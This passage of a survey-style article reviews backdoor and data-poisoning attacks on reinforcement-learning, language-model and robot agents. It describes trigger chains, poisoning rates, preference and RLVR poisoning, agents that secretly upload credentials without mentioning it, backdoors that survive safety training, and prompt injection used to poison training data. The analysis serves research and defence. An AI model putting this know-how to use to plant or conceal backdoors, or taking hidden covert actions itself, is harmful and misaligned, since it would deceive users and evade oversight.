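An attacker can run any published test before he uploads his copy. Search methods such as Plan2Cleanse improve on trying every possible trigger value, but a platform that finds nothing can only report that the agent passed a particular test. The coalition's scheme allows such a report, because anyone can sign a claim that a model has some property. Users are supposed to trust a signer less if they later discover that a claim was false, but if a backdoor is well hidden, they may never find out.

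### Have attacks like these happened?

Vyas and colleagues cite three real incidents to show that supply-chain attacks are practical. AIJacking exploited the way Hugging Face handled renamed repositories. An attacker could register the abandoned name, and any software that still used it would download the attacker's files. In the torchtriton case, a malicious package in the public Python index had the same name as a component of PyTorch, and the installer gave it priority. The XZ Utils compromise (CVE-2024-3094) added hidden code to a common compression library, which could let an attacker run commands on other people's machines.

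All three involved software or names, not a policy with a hidden response to a trigger. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that no one had previously explored backdoors in the components of reinforcement-learning software.

SLSA lists further incidents, several of which resemble an attack on an agent:

| Incident | What the attacker did | Closest case for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Compromised the build system, so that each build included malicious behaviour | An intruder in the provider's training run |
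| event-stream | Published a malicious version of a harmless-looking component | An altered training library |
| Codecov | Used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users download it | An altered agent under the provider's own name |
| Browserify | Uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to the original's | A republished copy with a similar name |

The Codecov case falls between the two scenarios, because the altered file comes from an outsider but appears in the official location. A signature helps here if the attacker has stolen the upload password but cannot sign as the provider. SLSA does not directly address the Browserify case, though a record linking a package to its source can support other defences.

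Maruseac also notes that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama, Meta's family of language models. One account belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. He mentions interns who sabotaged colleagues' training by altering a *checkpoint*, a saved intermediate version of a model. When training restarted from it, the resulting model was less accurate. The interns' timing and access were close to those in the scratch-training scenario, but a general loss of accuracy is ordinary sabotage and doesn't need a trigger.

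Researchers made the backdoored policies in the published attacks, from TrojDRL to InfrectroRL. A lack of reports of such attacks outside research would be weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because the scanners that found the malicious pickle files would not flag a backdoored policy.

### What do the rules require?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning (manipulation of training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components). According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, under an amendment that took effect that month.

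The duty falls mainly on the company that puts the high-risk system on the market. If a company builds a downloaded policy into a safety component for managing the electricity supply, it would have to consider both a backdoor from the original training and one added later. A "verified" badge on the download page would address only part of this risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices for software producers. Producers can use SLSA to measure their progress towards following it. A provider that trains agents could use both to protect its code and training machines, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the people who wrote its simulator.

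## Does the same pipeline apply to agents built on language models?

The same pipeline largely applies to agents built on language models. Such an agent also maps what it observes to its next action, and an attacker can train it to take a chosen action when a trigger appears. Injection differs most, because these agents start from a pretrained model and often learn by copying recorded behaviour. Most attackers therefore poison the recorded examples, and false rewards matter less than they do for the control agents described so far.

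### How the parts correspond

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent works. A program called a *harness* gives the language model the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of the session so far. The model outputs a message or a *tool call*, which is a structured command to, for example, read a file. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. Tool calls often run with the user's own privileges, so a hidden call could delete the user's files or upload passwords.

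| Part | Control agent | Language-model agent | Robot policy built on a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensor readings or a game screen | The user's request, web pages, tool results | Camera images, a written instruction, joint positions |
| Trigger | A false reading, a patch, another agent's moves | A phrase, a date, text on a page | An object, a phrase, false joint positions |
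| Target action | An engine burst or a turn | A tool call or a click | A movement or a sequence of movements |
| Injection | Altered transitions and rewards, or edited weights | Example trajectories, preference data, rewards, altered open weights | Mostly altered demonstrations |

The trigger can come from the user or from the agent's surroundings. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives as examples a keyword in the request and a particular file in a directory.

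### Chain-of-Trigger

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that needs several triggers in a fixed order. The agents shop in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the attacker wants them to buy the most expensive item. The first trigger is "tq", a meaningless string in the user's request. It makes the agent take a wrong action, which opens a page containing the second trigger. The agent's response to that opens a page containing the third. The later triggers are distinctive text that the attacker found by exploring the store beforehand, so he doesn't have to plant them.

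Let $tr_k$ be the $k$-th trigger, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, and $\mathbb{T}_{\text{seen}}$ the set of triggers the agent has already acted on. The agent takes the $k$-th wrong action only if

$$(tr_k\in o_t)\ \wedge\ \big(\{tr_1,\dots,tr_{k-1}\}=\mathbb{T}_{\text{seen}}\big)$$

If a trigger is missing or out of order, the agent takes a *rollback* action that stops the attack, so ordinary shoppers who come across the expensive item shouldn't activate the backdoor.

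Someone still has to put "tq" in the request. Qiu and colleagues assume the attacker does, but don't explain how he would get it into another person's request. The ordinary word "exactly" also worked as a first trigger. Users would type it themselves, perhaps so often that the strange purchases would attract attention.

Qiu and colleagues injected the backdoor through *supervised fine-tuning*, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They split 3,537 expert shopping episodes into steps and added steps with a correct trigger chain, a broken chain or triggers in the wrong order. If the published mixing ratios are shares of those episodes, about 71% of the examples for the text models are ordinary, 20% teach the attack and 9% teach the rollback. That is a far higher poisoning rate than in most attacks on training runs, but the attacker here trains and publishes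 the agent, so there is no need to keep the rate low.

In tests on 393 episodes, four text models with 7 or 8 billion weights had average attack success rates (ASR) of 0.97 to 1.00. None took a wrong action without a trigger, and an incomplete chain caused one in at most 4% of cases. The ASR is an average over three steps. If the steps were independent, Llama 3.1 would complete the whole chain in about $0.99\times0.98\times0.95\approx0.92$ of cases. (For a fifth model, which reads images of the store, one table gives an ASR of 1.00 at the third step and another gives 0.75.)

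### Did the backdoor make the agents more robust?

Qiu and colleagues claim that the poisoned data also made the agents better at ordinary shopping and at handling faulty pages. The best comparison is with a control, the same model fine-tuned only on ordinary examples. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when the store worked normally, when it returned an empty first page, and when it sometimes returned an unrelated page.

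| Model | Normal: control | Normal: backdoored | Empty page: control | Empty page: backdoored | Unrelated pages: control | Unrelated pages: backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

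The claim holds for AgentLM and AgentEvol, which other researchers had already trained for this store, but not for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. With those two models, the backdoored agent did worse in five of the six comparisons and tied at zero in the sixth.

AgentLM's gain in the normal store is too large to be due to a lucky choice of tasks. Of 200 tasks, the backdoored agent completed 28 that the control failed, while the control completed 4 that the backdoored agent failed. However, Qiu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the gain might not recur if the agents were retrained.

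AgentLM's gain with unrelated pages is weak evidence of robustness, because nearly all of it came from episodes in which every page was normal. In episodes where an unrelated page appeared, the backdoored agent completed only 1.8% of tasks and its control completed none. The backdoored AgentEvol completed 8.8% in such episodes, and its control also completed none. When the third page was empty instead of the first, the backdoored AgentLM did worse than its control (0.03 compared with 0.07).

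The control also had no rollback examples, and learning to recover from an unexpected page would probably help an agent without a backdoor too. A control trained on ordinary and rollback examples, without the attacker's actions, would show whether the backdoor itself contributes anything.

### How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

An attacker who supplies only part of the training data can plant a backdoor with far fewer examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the recordings used to fine-tune two kinds of agent, one that handles customer requests with tools and one that browses the web. The target action was to send private information to an outside server.

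For the customer-service agent, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1%, and 100 (2.5% of the data) gave 97%. The web agent needed 225 poisoned samples for any effect, and 454 (1% of the data) gave an ASR of 99.1%. Both agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the system date as the trigger. When the year is 2026, their agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights had an attack success rate of at least 99.6%.

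They then repeated the training 161 times with different amounts of data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, whatever their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 agents that learned the backdoor also made the hidden call on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Adding clean data gives little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, and may help the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. The two studies' figures, 100 and 750 examples, differ too much for either to be treated as a safe limit.

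### Injection through preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards. Developers often follow it with training on feedback, which offers attackers other ways in. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to score well. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it maximises

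$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned each of these stages in models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their trigger is a phrase that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. To poison the preference data, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers wherever the phrase appeared.

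| Poisoned stage | Poisoning rate | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, followed by clean DPO | Up to 4% | 0% |
| DPO only | 2% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 0.5% and 1% | 100% |
| Reward model only, followed by PPO | 5% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning and reward model, followed by PPO | 2% and 5% | High in the larger models |

The fine-tuning rates are shares of the 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a request, so Sanderson and colleagues are wrong to add the percentages into one budget. They also write that the 1.7-billion-parameter model entirely resisted the combined attack on PPO, but they name the same model in the caption of a plot where that attack mostly succeeds.

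Poisoned preferences don't always change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a hostile answer about AI was marked as the preferred one in 10% of the DPO pairs. After training, a Qwen model ranked the hostile answer higher in 99.6% of those pairs, up from 1.3%, but the attack carried over only partly to new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's. For example, if the hostile answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and the other's falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the hostile answer becomes twenty times as likely as the other, but the model still rarely writes it.

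In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers to problems in subjects such as maths or programming. Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, essentially robust to preference poisoning because it needs no preference data. But Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, found that an attacker can still plant a backdoor through the training prompts.

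Each poisoned prompt contains a problem, a harmful request, and a long instruction that acts as the trigger and leads the model to comply with the request some of the time. When the model refuses, it also stops before solving the problem, so it gets no reward. As in SCAB, the attack leaves the reward function unchanged.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

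$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers comply and solve the problem, so they get a reward of 1 each, and the other six refuse and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so complying has an advantage of about +1.7 and refusing about -0.6. If all eight refused, the rewards would all be equal, so the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

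Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data, to the training of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. With the trigger, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 14% to 69%. The abstract gives a 73% fall in safety, which doesn't match these results. Without the trigger, the models stayed about as safe and capable as cleanly trained ones. Part of the effect comes from the trigger instruction itself, which raised an unaltered model's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 23% to 31%, compared with 64.5% for the backdoored model.

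On the 3-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning gave a higher attack success rate than reward training on familiar kinds of request, 78.8% compared with 68.9%. On two tests of harmful tool use and code, reward training gave the higher rate, 81.9% compared with 38.9%. This suggests that a backdoor learned through rewards may generalize more widely to agent tasks.

None of these feedback experiments taught an agent a specific hidden tool call through rewards alone. Pallakonda and colleagues came closest by adding GRPO after fine-tuning and rewarding the hidden upload directly. This changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, because fine-tuning had already brought the rate close to 100%.

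### Does later training remove the backdoor?

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors in language models could survive safety training, especially in larger models, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). Backdoors survived new training in some later experiments but not in others, apparently depending on whether the training acted on the hidden behaviour.

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% for the customer-service agents and at 100% for the web agent. They also trained a poisoned customer-service agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its success at ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its ASR only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared, so training never penalized the hidden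 call.

An attacker can use the same effect to repair the damage that injecting a backdoor does to an agent. Syros and colleagues inject the backdoor by fine-tuning, which makes the agent worse at coding, then use reinforcement learning to restore its ordinary performance. The attack success rate was as high as 96.2%, and some of the finished agents scored higher than the clean version on standard tests.

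By contrast, in the chat experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean DPO or PPO reduced the attack success rate of the fine-tuning backdoor to nearly zero, probably because their preference data taught the model to avoid the harmful answers that the backdoor was meant to produce.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the backdoor was only dormant, because poisoning both fine-tuning and the reward model worked when poisoning either one alone did not. But in those tests, the poisoned training replaced the clean training instead of following it. When they ran clean DPO between the two poisoned stages, the poisoned reward model could not revive the backdoor. Clean training may therefore have removed more of it than they suggest.

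### Robot policies that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. It usually learns by copying demonstrations, much like the models TrojanTO attacks, and the attacks on it look similar too. In *TrapVLA* (2026), the attacker adds a phrase to the start of the instruction and trains the model to reduce its error on clean demonstrations and on demonstrations of a chosen failure at the same time.

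*TMT* (2026) compares three attacks on a simulated robot that has to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, a white patch makes the robot move away from the objects. Under GoBA, the robot picks up and carries a box placed there by the attacker instead of the groceries. Under DropVLA, a red dot makes the gripper open mid-task. The robot under GoBA moves as smoothly as one that is working properly, so an observer would have to know the instruction to notice the mistake.

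The choice of trigger again determines how practical the attack is. *BadVLA* (2025) shows that ordinary objects such as mugs can activate its backdoor, so triggering it requires no access to the robot's software. *FlowHijack* (2026) argues that text triggers are weaker, because these models rely mainly on visual input and users would notice extra words in their instructions. *AttackVLA* (2025) combines an object with a phrase to start a long sequence of movements. The attack in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) feeds the model false joint positions at every step, so it requires control over the robot's internal data.

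### What doesn't carry over from small control policies?

Most developers download a language model and fine-tune it instead of training one from scratch, and they often publish the result. An altered copy therefore gives a platform's operators even less reason for suspicion than an altered control agent does.

Pretraining also affects which triggers are easy to learn. With 5% of the data poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues' web agent had an attack success rate of 98.2% for a trigger in natural language and 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Lunar Lander policies have no prior knowledge that would make some triggers easier to learn.

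The networks are also much larger, with up to 32 billion weights in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. At the same poisoning rate, the attack success rate was 47% for their 3-billion-weight model and over 99% for the three larger ones. These pretrained models didn't resist backdoors the way Ma and colleagues' finished robot agents did. Their size may be one reason, but the attack method also differed. These models learned to copy a recorded action, which is easier than discovering it by trial and error.

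A backdoored control policy fits one set of sensors and actions, but a coding model can run in different harnesses, and the attacker can't choose which one the victim will use. Syros and colleagues found that an attacker can train a coding model so that its backdoor works in several harnesses, or in only one.

Language models also produce text that a defender can read. In Syros and colleagues' attack, the model acknowledges the trigger in its written reasoning, and the attack almost stopped working when they left these acknowledgements out of the training data. *SilentCall* shows that the final reply is less useful to a defender. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore check each tool call before it runs. In their test, the monitor caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, but every malicious call used the same command.

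### How does a backdoor differ from prompt injection?

In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and an unaltered model follows them. A backdoor requires altered weights, but its trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction. The trigger could be a system date, which a filter for hidden instructions would not flag.

An attacker can also use prompt injection to create a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues placed instructions in web pages and tool results that a stronger "teacher" agent encountered while collecting training recordings. The teacher obeyed some of them, and a smaller agent trained on its recordings learned to do the same. As with Daze and SCAB, the attacker never altered the training data directly.

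The trigger in this experiment was the injected text, so Boisvert and colleagues also tested it as ordinary prompt injection on the smaller agents before fine-tuning. It worked in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks, compared with 100% and 91.65% after the poisoned fine-tuning. Most of the effect in customer service and about half of it on the web therefore appeared only after fine-tuning. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the web agent completed 0.6% of its ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and about 16% afterwards. An agent fine-tuned on clean recordings would be a better control.
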